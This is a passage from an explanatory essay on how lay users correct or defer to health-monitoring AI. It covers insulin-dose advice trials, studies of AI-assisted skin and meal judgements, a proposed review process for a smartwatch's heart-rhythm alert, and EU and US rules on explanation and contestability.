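2. The software looked for a similar earlier meal and used the insulin settings stored with it to suggest a dose.
3. The user accepted the dose or rejected it. If she rejected it, the app asked how much insulin she had taken.
4. The software checked her glucose after the meal. If it had ended up outside the target range, the software proposed new settings for similar meals.
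5. Clinicians reviewed the proposals twice a week, and only the cases they approved could influence later doses.

To learn safely, the software needs to know the dose the user actually took. Suppose the app suggests 4 units of insulin, the user takes 2.5 and her glucose ends up too high. If the software assumed she had taken 4 units, it would conclude that 4 was too little and suggest more next time. With the real dose recorded, it can judge the effect of 2.5 units. This is one reason to keep both the prediction and the override.

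Clinicians also removed cases they could learn little from. They rejected a case if the user had eaten again or taken more insulin within five hours, if the glucose readings were poor, if more than 4 units of insulin were still active, or if the meal was only a snack. Even with continuous glucose readings, only 46% of a typical participant's cases gave clear enough evidence to change the settings. The researchers think software could apply these rules automatically, which would be necessary if many people used the system.

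### What the PEPPER trial found

The trial included 54 adults who used either a pump or injections. They were due to spend 12 weeks with PEPPER and 12 with a standard calculator, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range for a median of 62.5% of the time with PEPPER and 58.4% with the standard calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.27).

The trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. Its planners chose a sample size to detect a difference of 10.7 percentage points. The maker of the insulin pump then left the market, and ten people had to stop before trying the second calculator. The result gives no good evidence that adaptive advice improves glucose control, though it doesn't show that the advice is useless.

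Participants accepted a median of 87% of PEPPER's suggestions, close to the figure for the ordinary pump calculators. When rejecting a suggestion, the typical participant chose a lower dose 59% of the time, and the median change was 1.5 units, whether up or down. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL with each unit, that would change glucose by about 75 mg/dL, which is enough to matter. Avari and colleagues did not report whether glucose was better after these changes.

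Participants also felt that their glucose was low more often with PEPPER, although sensor data showed no such difference. The researchers suspect that PEPPER's extra warnings about predicted lows caused this impression. Users can know what they ate and what they plan to do, but their reports of how often their glucose was low may reflect the alerts they received.

All the participants had completed training in diabetes management and could count carbohydrates, so although they were lay users, they were far better prepared to question a dose than most people are to question a heart-rhythm alert. The trial also tested the learning calculator, the new warnings and the safety limits together, so it can't show how much the users' own doses contributed to the result.

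### Limits on the dose

PEPPER's settings included the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the software kept each suggested dose within what this ratio would give if it were 30% higher or lower. For a 60-gram meal and a ratio of 15 grams per unit, the usual dose is 60/15, or 4 units. The ratio could vary from 10.5 to 19.5 grams, which allowed about 3.1 to 5.7 units for the food part of the dose. A similar limit applied to the part that corrects high glucose. The limits took effect for a median of 5% of suggestions.

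The limits applied to the suggested dose, not to what the user then decided to take. No app can stop someone from injecting a different amount with a pen. A pump can block a dose, but a strict limit could also block one that the user needs for an unusually large meal.

A better approach is to make some overrides harder than others, depending on the possible harm and on what the user can know. If an insulin pump user lowers a suggested dose because she is about to exercise, the pump should accept the change and offer to save the reason. If she raises a dose an hour after another one, the pump can estimate how much insulin is still active more reliably than she can by feel. It could show her this figure and ask her to confirm. Clinicians would have to set the point at which the pump asks for confirmation, and a higher limit that the user cannot override.

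Users can also change the dose by changing what they tell the calculator. *Clinical performance of Hedia Diabetes Assistant bolus calculator for diabetes management* (Pedersen, Østerskov and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by the calculator's maker, describes how the calculator lowers its suggested dose when the user enters physical activity. If her glucose is too low, it recommends carbohydrate instead of insulin. Entering a planned ride is better than just taking less insulin, because the record then contains the reason. But a user who wants more insulin could enter food that she hasn't eaten. She would get the higher dose, but the record would then include a false meal, which could mislead anyone who later used it to adjust her settings.

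### Finding out how far an edit reaches

Existing products and research systems give users different kinds of control. The Medtronic pumps in Groat and colleagues' study let people change the suggested dose, spread it over a longer time or skip the calculator. *A Context-Assisted, Semi-Automated Activity Recall Interface Allowing Uncertainty* notes that Fitbit and Strava let people start and stop a recording themselves, which avoids a wrong guess about when a ride began but fails if they forget to press "Stop". The labelling screen in the same paper let people change the activity and its times.

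An "Edit" button alone doesn't tell the user which of the four things she is changing. She can find out a good deal by correcting one harmless entry, such as a ride logged as a walk:

- If the calories and weekly totals change, the edit has reached the stored record.
- If she can still see the original label and restore it, the app has kept both.
- If a connected app or a relative's phone still shows a walk, the correction hasn't reached everyone who received the prediction.

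If the watch recognises her next ride, she can't tell whether it learned from her correction or the road was smoother that day. Only the maker can tell her whether her corrections train a model, whose model it is and how to withdraw them. That information belongs next to the button, in a sentence such as "This changes your log and totals. It does not change how your watch recognises rides."

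## Whether lay users notice when the model is wrong

An "Edit" button improves a record only if the user corrects the watch's wrong predictions without changing the right ones. Someone who overrides predictions freely can end up with a worse record than someone who never overrides any.

### When the user's final say helps

The result depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of predictions that are right, *c* the share of the model's errors that the user corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that she spoils. After her changes, the share of right answers is:

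*a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c*

This is higher than the model's own accuracy when:

*(1 − a)c > ah*

Suppose the watch labels 200 trips and gets 180 right (*a* = 90%). The cyclist corrects 15 of the 20 errors (*c* = 75%) but mistakenly changes 9 of the 180 correct labels (*h* = 5%), perhaps because she mixes up two days. Now 186 labels are right, or 93%.

Then an update raises the model's accuracy to 96%, and she keeps changing right and wrong labels at the same rates as before. The model now makes only 8 errors in 200 trips. She corrects 6 of them but makes about 10 right labels wrong, which lowers accuracy to about 94%. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to find, so the user has to be more selective to improve on it. To raise accuracy, *c* has to be more than 9 times *h* when the model is 90% accurate and more than 24 times *h* when it is 96% accurate.

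In the earlier example of 100 rhythm alerts, most people felt fine whether or not their alert was correct. If everyone who felt fine rejected the alert, they would reject 19 of the 20 false alerts but also 72 of the 80 correct ones. Only 27 people would reach the right conclusion, compared with 80 if everyone accepted the alert.

### Judging skin images with an AI's help

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how people respond to right and wrong predictions about photographs of skin. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole (nevus). Participants first read a guide to the warning signs and practised on two examples, then judged 12 images each, with and without the AI's help. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about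 10 of the 12.

With the AI's help, participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The AI alone was 83.3% accurate, so participants would have done better on average by copying its answers. They must have answered wrongly on at least 9% of the images that the AI got right, and on more if they corrected any of its errors. Nearly all the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

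Participants saw the AI's answer in one of four forms. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
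| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The preprint dates from December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the written explanation and for the wrong prediction shown alone.

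The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. This suggests that it made people follow the AI more without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. The statistical support is moderate. For wrong predictions alone, the difference between the written explanation and the bare prediction could be due to chance (P = 0.11), but there is stronger evidence that the explanation widened the gap between the results for right and wrong predictions (P = 0.03).

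The researchers gave GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, each image with a separate diagnostic AI's diagnosis and told it only to list reasons for that diagnosis. It therefore listed reasons even when the diagnosis was wrong. For one unusual but harmless mole that the diagnostic AI had classed as melanoma, GPT-4V listed the mole's mismatched halves as a reason. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and participants had just read about it in the guide.

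The experiment therefore tested plausible reasons rather than faithful ones, and reasons that had passed a faithfulness test might mislead people less. Participants also judged the quality of explanations poorly. When the AI was right, written explanations that three dermatologists had rated as poor raised accuracy more than poorly rated heat maps or sets of similar images did. When the AI was wrong, people given written explanations were also worse at judging which of their own answers to trust.

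### How the effect depends on the AI's accuracy

A loss of 21.1 points sounds worse than a gain of 13.4, but the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. For an AI with accuracy *a*, the average change with written explanations would be:

*13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)*

The same calculation with 8.6 and 14.6 gives the change for the prediction and confidence alone:

| AI's accuracy | Change with written explanation | Change with prediction and confidence only |
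|---|---|---|
| 55% | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| 75% | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| 83.3% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |

The written explanation starts to help when the model is about 61% accurate, and the bare prediction when it is about 63% accurate. Above roughly 58% accuracy, people do better with the written explanation than without it. By this measure, the maker of a good model should use the most persuasive text available.

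A model may be accurate on average but poor for a particular user. If it is right 95% of the time overall but 55% of the time for people with a weak sensor signal, the text shown with its predictions would help most users but leave that group worse off than if they had used no AI. Those users can't tell from the text that they are in the group.

The calculation also assumes that the gains and losses stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes, which is unlikely. People might trust an AI less after seeing many mistakes, and more after a long run of good answers. A better model would also err on different images, which people might find easier or harder to judge.

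### Seeing the AI's answer first

Some participants judged each image before they saw the AI's answer. The others saw the answer from the start, then judged the image again with it hidden. On the second judgement, the two groups' accuracy differed by half a percentage point (P = 0.65).

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on images that the AI had right. Among lay people, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant for any of the four displays. The abstract states more firmly that outcomes were worse when people saw a wrong answer first, which the results for lay people make plausible but don't establish.

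Deferential participants had been less accurate without the AI than the other participants (65.8% against 72.5%). The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This may be true, but the way they defined "deferential" accounts for part of the gap. Each person saw only two images that the AI got wrong, and someone who misjudged both without being swayed by the AI would also count as deferential.

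### Why physicians were harder to mislead

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians received help from a similar system, and its wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy. Xu, quoted in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, explains that experts can check the AI's reasons against what they already know, whereas a less experienced person may treat those reasons as part of the evidence.

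The comparison with lay people is weaker than it looks, because the physicians had the different and much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. Medical students who did the same task are a fairer comparison, and they were more often deferential than the physicians (P = 0.04). Training therefore seems to protect people, but the two experiments can't show by how much.

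The protection was also limited, since the share of physicians who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the AI's answer first with a written explanation. Adding the explanation did not clearly make them more accurate. The accuracy of their first answers improved by 17.7 points with the explanation and 25.8 points with only the prediction and confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

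### Choosing meals for someone with diabetes

A second experiment allows *c* and *h* to be calculated directly. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes which of two photographed meals would keep blood sugar steadier in someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants chose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer with one of six kinds of extra help.

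The paper's counts show how the AI's suggestion changed their choices:

| Participant's choice before and after the suggestion | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right, then wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong, then right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 281 | 264 |

The AI was right in 1,674 of 2,160 cases, so *a* is 77.5%. When it was wrong, participants ended with the right answer in 128 of 486 cases, which makes *c* about 26%. When it was right, they ended with the wrong answer in 343 of 1,674 cases, so *h* is about 20%. The condition fails by a wide margin:

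*0.225 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06, which is less than 0.775 × 0.20 ≈ 0.16*

Participants improved from 64.6% alone to 67.5% with the suggestion, but the AI would have scored 77.5% without them.

People showed almost no ability to tell which of the AI's suggestions to accept, switching to wrong ones about as often as to right ones. Of those who had chosen the right meal and then saw a wrong suggestion, 46% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who had chosen the wrong meal and then saw a right suggestion.

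The AI's errors were also hard for people to catch. On their own, participants chose correctly in 71% of the cases the AI got right, but in only 42% of the cases it got wrong. A user who tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the model is a poor check on it, however carefully she thinks. She is more useful when she has evidence the model lacks, as the cyclist does.

Some errors were obvious to participants. One complained that the AI kept identifying pizza on a plate that clearly had none, and another noticed the same kind of mistake and wanted to choose the opposite meal. They could spot these errors without knowing anything about blood sugar. This supports designing health monitors to show simple facts beside the predictions that depend on them, such as when the user went to bed or which wrist the watch was on, so that she can check them.

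### Readings of mood, stress and sleep

Neither experiment tested predictions about the participant's own state. People have direct evidence of their mood and some memory of how they slept, so they should be harder to mislead about these than about a photograph of someone else's skin. But they may still be misled. The E-meter's coloured words made people more forgiving of its errors about their mood, and PEPPER's extra warnings may have made people feel that their glucose was low more often than it was.

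These results are indirect. The E-meter participants judged the program's accuracy, but nobody tested whether they came to feel differently. A low-glucose warning concerns something people can only partly feel. Neither study examined whether someone who remembered a good night would decide she had slept badly after seeing a poor sleep score. For designers, this is a risk to test for rather than an established effect.

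Health-monitoring apps can reduce the risk that users accept a wrong interpretation by describing what the sensor measured. A watch that detects a fast pulse can't tell from that alone whether the user is worried, excited or climbing stairs. The message "Your pulse was faster than usual between two and three" lets the user decide what the reading means, while "You were stressed" can contradict her own account. Her account of her mood should normally take priority, because no better measurement exists to correct it.

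The watch can also display the question "How did you sleep?" before it shows its rating. Users who answer after seeing the rating may only repeat it, as they may with suggested activity labels.

### Rejecting a correct prediction

In the meal experiment, participants ignored the AI's good advice more often than its bad advice misled them, although most warnings about health AI concern people who follow it too readily. Participants who had first chosen the wrong meal ignored a correct suggestion 281 times, while a wrong suggestion led participants to abandon a right answer only 94 times. Participants ended with a wrong answer 343 times after a correct suggestion and 358 times after a wrong one, but in 264 of those 358 cases they had already chosen the wrong meal before seeing the suggestion.

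For a health alert, the two errors also have different costs. Accepting a false rhythm alert may lead to worry and an unnecessary appointment, whereas rejecting a true one may leave a disorder untreated. If *V* is the benefit of rejecting a false alert and *L* is the harm of rejecting a true one, the condition becomes:

*(1 − a)cV > ahL*

In the earlier group, the share of alerts that are true, *a*, is only 9%, so 90 of every 1,000 alerts are true and 910 are false. If users reject half of the false alerts and a fifth of the true ones, they avoid 455 false alarms but miss 18 real cases. Their judgement is therefore worthwhile unless missing a case is more than about 25 times as bad as following up a false alarm, which it might well be for a disorder that can cause a stroke.

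If nine out of ten alerts are false, a user who has learned to ignore them is being reasonable, which complicates the usual complaint that people ignore alarms. To solve the problem, the maker has to reduce false alerts or give her a way to identify them, such as a second recording with a better sensor, rather than ask her to trust the watch more.

When the model misses a problem, users have no alert to reject. A woman whose heart is pounding may look at her watch, see no warning and decide that nothing is wrong. She has deferred to the model, but a count of overrides would not include her decision. The app should therefore let users report symptoms at any time and show the emergency advice whether or not the model has found anything.

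### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most popular remedy is to ask for the user's own judgement first. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the skin study, suggests that users give their own diagnosis before the AI points out other possibilities. The results so far are modest. Asking first made no clear difference to lay people's final accuracy in the skin study. In the meal experiment, everyone chose alone first, yet nearly half of those who were right gave up their answer when the AI disagreed.

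Asking the cyclist first still makes sense for the bicycle ride, because they know the answer and can give it in seconds. The watch has to show the rhythm alert immediately, so questions about symptoms or a loose strap have to come afterwards.

The other remedies come mainly from the six kinds of help in the meal experiment, each of which 18 people used:

| Extra help | What participants saw or did |
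|---|---|
| Written reasons | Read why the AI preferred one meal |
| Labelled pictures | Saw the foods that the AI had identified |
| Confidence levels | Saw percentages for the AI's confidence and their own estimated chance of being right |
| Self-rating | Rated their own confidence and guessed the AI's |
| Questions | Read questions about how each meal affects blood sugar |
| Past accuracy | Saw a chart of their own and the AI's earlier results |

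Confidence levels are the only aid that the paper consistently reports as improving accuracy (P = 0.004). The text is inconsistent about whether written reasons or labelled pictures were the other aid that worked. Self-rating and questions did not significantly improve accuracy, and the result for the past-accuracy chart was borderline (P = 0.09). The paper also reports a significant fall in trust, but the text attributes it to the questions and the table attributes it to the chart.

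Even the result for confidence levels needs to be read with care. The researchers prompted a language model to give the AI's confidence as a percentage, and they did not report whether it was calibrated. They also used a language model to estimate the participant's chance of being right, and included the correct answer in the prompt. A real app would not have that answer, so the display may have given participants a hint that the app could not. Participants also saw each pair of meals for a third time at this stage, and some may have improved simply by thinking again.

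Participants had already seen the AI's suggestion when they got the questions, so the experiment can't show whether people would do better if the app asked "Which meal has more fibre?" without showing its own choice. That would be worth testing for meals, where the user can look at the plate.

Feedback on past accuracy is also hard to provide in practice, because the chart needs the right answer to every earlier question. The researchers had those answers, but a watch usually doesn't. Users' corrections can't replace them, because users can correct only the errors they notice.

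Xu and colleagues recommend that systems for the public use similar images instead of fluent text, because comparing images takes active thought. Their results give this only limited support, since similar images reduced accuracy less than text did when the AI was wrong, but more than showing only the prediction and confidence. They also propose showing the AI's uncertainty in each case. In the Columbia DBMI article, Xu adds that a health AI should sometimes show people a plain warning not to rely heavily on its answer. Neither experiment tested such a warning, and it would help only if it appeared on the cases the model gets wrong.

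### From one sitting to months of wearing a device

Participants in the skin study judged 12 photographs of strangers in one online session, with no medical history to consider and nothing to lose from a mistake. A person who gets an alert about her own heart may think harder, or may be too frightened to think clearly. Melanomas were also far more common in the photographs than they are among ordinary moles. The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to how a watch's alerts would affect its users.

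The direction of the findings is more likely to carry over to users in a similar position. Like someone looking at an unfamiliar mole, the woman with the rhythm alert has little evidence of her own, so a fluent explanation could easily persuade her. The cyclist, however, knows she was riding, and neither experiment gives reason to doubt that she would notice a ride logged as a walk if she looked at the log.

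Chen and colleagues point out that people's reliance on an AI may change as they use it for longer. On a watch, it could change differently for different predictions. Someone who makes two trips a day gets more than 700 activity labels a year. If 10% are wrong, she has about 70 chances to learn where the model fails. She may get only one rhythm alert in the same year and never find out whether it was right, so she would learn very little about the alerts from months of wearing the watch.

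A user might also judge one model by how accurate another is. If her watch always recognises her rides, she could trust its heart alerts too much, and if it keeps getting her rides wrong, she could dismiss a correct alert. The two models may share almost nothing, which is another reason to name the model behind each prediction.

To measure *c* and *h* for rhythm alerts, researchers would have to follow people wearing the watch in daily life, record what they do about each alert, and check the alert against an electrical recording from the same night. Estimating *c* to within 10 percentage points would require about 96 false alerts. If 80% of alerts are true, researchers would need about 480 alerts to get that many. At the rate of notifications in the Apple Heart Study, that would take more than 90,000 wearers, and comparing two versions of the alert screen would take at least twice as many.

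## Taking the dispute to a person, and the rights that support it

The woman with the rhythm alert can't check it from her own memory or by rerunning the software, because she slept through the episode and Night Rhythm will give the same 0.80 each time it runs on the same recording. If she thinks the alert is wrong, she needs someone who can read the recording, arrange a better test and correct the record. Whether she can get that help depends on the maker's review process and on the law.

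### Explaining a diagnosis so that a patient can dispute it

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), the philosopher Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, a doctor and philosopher, argue that patients should get enough information to contest an AI system's diagnosis. They call this standard "effective contestability". They start from the vagueness of "explainability", which could require showing why a diagnosis is scientifically the best account of the patient's symptoms, or only stating that a machine reached it from health data. In their view, a right to disagree is empty unless the patient can also demand an adequate explanation.

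Earlier work on contestable AI mostly helped experts challenge a system's reasoning as they used it. Ploug and Holm ask what a patient needs once she has a diagnosis. They list 13 pieces of information under four headings, shown here with invented answers for the rhythm alert:

| What the patient can dispute | What she should be able to find out | Answer for the rhythm alert |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | Types of data; where they came from | Pulse and movement, from the watch's own sensors |
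| Bias | Training data; who labelled them; tests for bias | Recordings of 12,000 adults; labels by heart specialists; tests by age and skin tone |
| Performance | How well the system performs; how developers tested it; key inputs; alternatives and their probabilities; what would reopen the decision | About 80 in 100 such alerts are correct, compared with electrical recordings; uneven gaps between beats; a 20% chance that the rhythm was regular; new evidence about that night |
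| Division of labour | What the AI did; what health professionals did; who is responsible | The model sent the alert; no professional has seen it; the maker is responsible for it |

They base the first heading on privacy and the harm that wrong or outdated data can do, the second on protection from discrimination, and the last two on protection from harm. The provenance record can supply the answers about data, but the maker has to add the answers about labelling, bias tests and responsibility.

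Knowing that an AI sometimes makes mistakes does little to help a patient dispute a particular diagnosis. Ploug and Holm therefore include the key inputs, the alternatives and the conditions for reconsidering the decision in the information a patient needs. The last of these matters most for a device used at home. In a hospital, a doctor may check the AI's suggestion before the patient hears it, but a watch sends its alert straight to the wearer, who should be told that nobody has checked it.

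If this information gives a patient grounds to suspect bias, Ploug and Holm think she should be able to have her own case investigated. A reviewer could change some of the input and see whether the result changes. This would not work well for testing whether skin tone biased the watch's alert, because skin affects the light signal before the model receives it. The reviewer would instead need to compare the alert with an electrical recording of her heart.

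Few patients would want all 13 items. Ploug and Holm propose telling every patient that an AI system contributed to the advice, and making the other items available to patients who contest it. Developers and hospitals therefore have to keep the information ready, and hospitals have to train staff to explain it.

### The case for a second opinion

Information alone doesn't give the woman anyone to take her dispute to. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that health systems should have a duty to provide an independent assessment. Their argument has five premises:

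1. People are entitled to effective ways of protecting themselves from harm.
2. AI diagnosis will always harm some people, because it can't be perfectly accurate and free of bias.
3. Other rights, such as refusing AI diagnosis, protect people less well.
4. A second opinion protects them effectively against some of the harm.
5. No compelling reason counts against offering one.

The third premise rests on a practical difference between refusing AI diagnosis and getting a second opinion. A patient who refuses avoids the AI's errors but loses its benefits, while a second opinion lets her keep the benefits and still try to correct an error.

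Ploug and Holm have to show why AI calls for a special right when doctors also make mistakes. One reason is that an AI model that doesn't change will repeat its error whenever it gets the same data, while a doctor can look again and reach a different conclusion. Another is that doctors may defer to AI or lose skills by using it, in which case the treating doctor is no longer an independent check.

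The fourth premise has the least support, since Ploug and Holm present no trial in which second opinions corrected AI diagnoses. Its value also depends on how good the second opinion is. Suppose 100 people dispute their rhythm alerts, and 80 of the alerts are correct. A second reader recognises 90% of irregular rhythms and 90% of regular ones, and makes errors independently of the watch:

| Second reader's finding | Irregular rhythm | Regular rhythm | Chance that the rhythm was irregular |
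|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Regular | 8 | 18 | 31% |

A second opinion would correctly reassure most people whose rhythm was regular, but nearly a third of those told "regular" would have had an irregular rhythm. A reviewer who judges a rhythm regular should therefore still recommend an electrical test rather than close the case.

Ploug and Holm suggest that another AI system could provide the second opinion more cheaply than a doctor, and that patients might eventually be offered only that option. The second system would have to be substantially independent of the first, though they leave open what this requires. For the watch, another model that reads the same pulse signal would not be independent enough. An electrical recording would provide separate evidence, but only about the night it was made.

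### Cost, understanding and the need for reasons

The 13 items and the reviews cost money. Ploug and Holm accept this, but point out that collecting information and training staff doesn't make the AI less accurate. Their standard is weaker than simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through every calculation the model made, so developers could still use a neural network.

A rough calculation suggests that a first review of heart alerts would be affordable. At the Apple Heart Study's notification rate, about 5,200 of every million wearers would get an alert. If all of them asked for a 15-minute review, reviewers would need 1,300 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Electrical tests and doctors' appointments would cost much more, and a less selective detector would produce more disputes.

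Patients may also be unable to use the information. Ploug and Holm themselves expect most patients to accept the professional's explanation without contesting anything. The public's poor understanding of the QCancer explanations is another reason to doubt that patients could use it. But someone else can use the information on a patient's behalf. Even if the woman doesn't know what a bias test involves, her doctor could see that it included nobody her age.

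The woman may not need an explanation to contest the alert. She could just ask a doctor to repeat the test, as patients already do when they want a second opinion on a diagnosis. A maker should therefore not require her to identify an error before it accepts a dispute. But the reviewer needs the recording and the alternatives to judge what went wrong. An explanation can also help the woman decide whether to request a review, and notice if the reviewer has ignored her reason.

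### A review route for the rhythm alert

The button marked "Question this result" could start the following process. The stages and time limits are a proposal for the invented watch, and clinicians would have to approve them:

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | The watch | One minute | It repeats the emergency advice, asks about the strap and settings, and reruns the model if a setting was wrong |
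| Request | The user | None | She checks the file and sends it |
| Technical review | A technician | One working day | The technician checks the signal, the settings and known faults in that version |
| Medical review | A clinician trained to read heart rhythms | Three working days from the request | The clinician reads the recording and recommends what to do next |
| Fault investigation | The maker's safety team | Starts the day a reviewer finds a fault | The team looks for other users with the same problem |

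The file should contain the provenance record, the full 37-minute recording and the data from the seven earlier nights used for comparison. The woman can add symptoms, medicines and her reason for disputing the alert, but should be able to send the file without giving a reason. Before she presses "Send", the app should show who will receive the file and let her remove anything she doesn't want to share.

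The technician can reject a poor recording but should not tell her that her heart is healthy. The clinician should make that judgement, and should read the recording before seeing the model's score. Ploug and Holm define a second opinion as one not influenced by the first team's views, and a clinician who has already seen "80% irregular" may not meet that standard.

The time limits are short because the original alert advised her to contact her doctor within the week, and a review that took a month would come too late to help her decide whether to do so. Asking for a review should never pause that advice. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the app should tell her to see her doctor without waiting for the review.

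The review can end in agreement, disagreement, a finding that nobody can tell, or the discovery of a fault. The app stores the outcome beside the original score, with the date, the reviewer's role and the reason. She might read:

> A heart rhythm specialist reviewed your recording today. Your beats were uneven for about 20 minutes. A pulse signal cannot show whether this was atrial fibrillation or extra heartbeats.
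>
> Your original result is still in your record, with this review beside it. Ask your doctor for an electrical heart test.
>
> *Send both to my doctor* / *Ask for a different reviewer*

The user's own doctor or another outside clinician should be able to receive the same file, because the maker pays the first reviewer and has an interest in the result.

A fault may affect many people who never complained. Suppose the technician finds that version 4.2 counts some beats twice when the strap is loose. The safety team should search for other alerts from that version with the same signal pattern, warn the users who received them and correct the software. It should also check whether the fault hid any real episodes. If the fault may have contributed to serious harm, the maker should report it to the medical device regulator, and the app should tell the woman how to report it herself.

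Users must also be able to use this route to complain when the app fails to alert them. For these complaints, the app needs a separate "Report a problem" button that saves the recording from the time of the symptoms.

### Data and decisions in European law

Makers don't have to offer such a route just because a user wants one. In the European Union, her clearest individual rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data. It lets her ask the maker for a copy of her data and have inaccurate data corrected, such as a profile that lists the wrong wrist.

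It is less clear whether she can have the 80% corrected. The model may have calculated it properly from the recording, and an 80% chance is not false just because her rhythm turned out to be regular. A more realistic request may be for the maker to store her objection or a doctor's finding next to the prediction.

The GDPR also protects people from some automated decisions. A law firm's commentary, Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, explains that Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows exceptions, but people subject to such a decision may still be entitled to give their view and contest it. The decisive point for a watch is therefore who makes a decision with its output. These are likely readings of the rule rather than court rulings on health monitors:

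| What happens after the alert | Does the protection apply? |
|---|---|
| The woman decides whether to see a doctor | Probably not, because nobody else has made a decision about her |
| A doctor examines her and decides on a test | Probably not, because a person made the decision |
| An insurer's software refuses her cover because of the alert | Probably yes |
| An insurer's employee refuses her cover and relies almost entirely on the watch's risk score | Possibly yes |

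The last case is uncertain because of a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. An insurer that used a health score in the same way might come under this rule, but the ruling concerned credit.

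In a later credit case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check had rated their credit as too poor. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must be able to understand which of their data an organisation used and how, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

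The court thought it could be appropriate to tell a person how much a change in the data would have changed the result, which is similar to a "what if" explanation. Sending the person an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

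If an insurer used the woman's watch data to automatically refuse her cover, this ruling would help her demand reasons. It does not establish that the watch's maker owes her the same explanation when the watch only shows her an alert. She may be able to get the recording as personal data but still have no right to make anyone review the model's conclusion.

### What the AI Act adds for someone at home

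The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules according to the risk a system poses. Ploug and Holm, writing about the 2021 proposal, expected AI for diagnosis to fall into the high-risk category. The proposed rules required good data, consistent performance, enough transparency and a design that lets people oversee the system.

These duties should make a high-risk heart monitor safer, but most do not entitle its wearer to demand anything. The Act places them mainly on makers and on "deployers", the organisations or professionals that use an AI system in their work. Someone who wears a watch for private purposes is not a deployer. A hospital must organise human oversight of a high-risk system it uses, but no professional is watching when the woman's alert appears at home.

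The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes with certain listed high-risk systems, if those decisions have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The right could apply when a public body uses AI to help decide who is entitled to health services. It does not apply to a rhythm alert on a private watch, because no deployer has made a decision. If the watch contains a conversational AI system, though, the Act requires its maker to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

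The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

In a commentary described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug and colleagues argue that rules based on risk overlook differences in what patients value. They want patients to have stronger rights to request an explanation, give or withdraw consent, and seek a second opinion. These are proposals, and if they became law, the wording would need to cover devices used without a doctor.

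### American rules for patients and clinicians

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how to regulate software partly by who will use it. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a medical device. Software for health professionals can avoid that status if it meets four conditions:

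- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
- It supports the professional's judgement without replacing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also flag missing or corrupted data. These recommendations apply to AI as well as to simpler methods, and they are close to what Ploug and Holm want for patients. But software that showed all this to a lay user would still be a device. Makers of software for clinicians therefore have an incentive to explain it that makers of software for patients lack.

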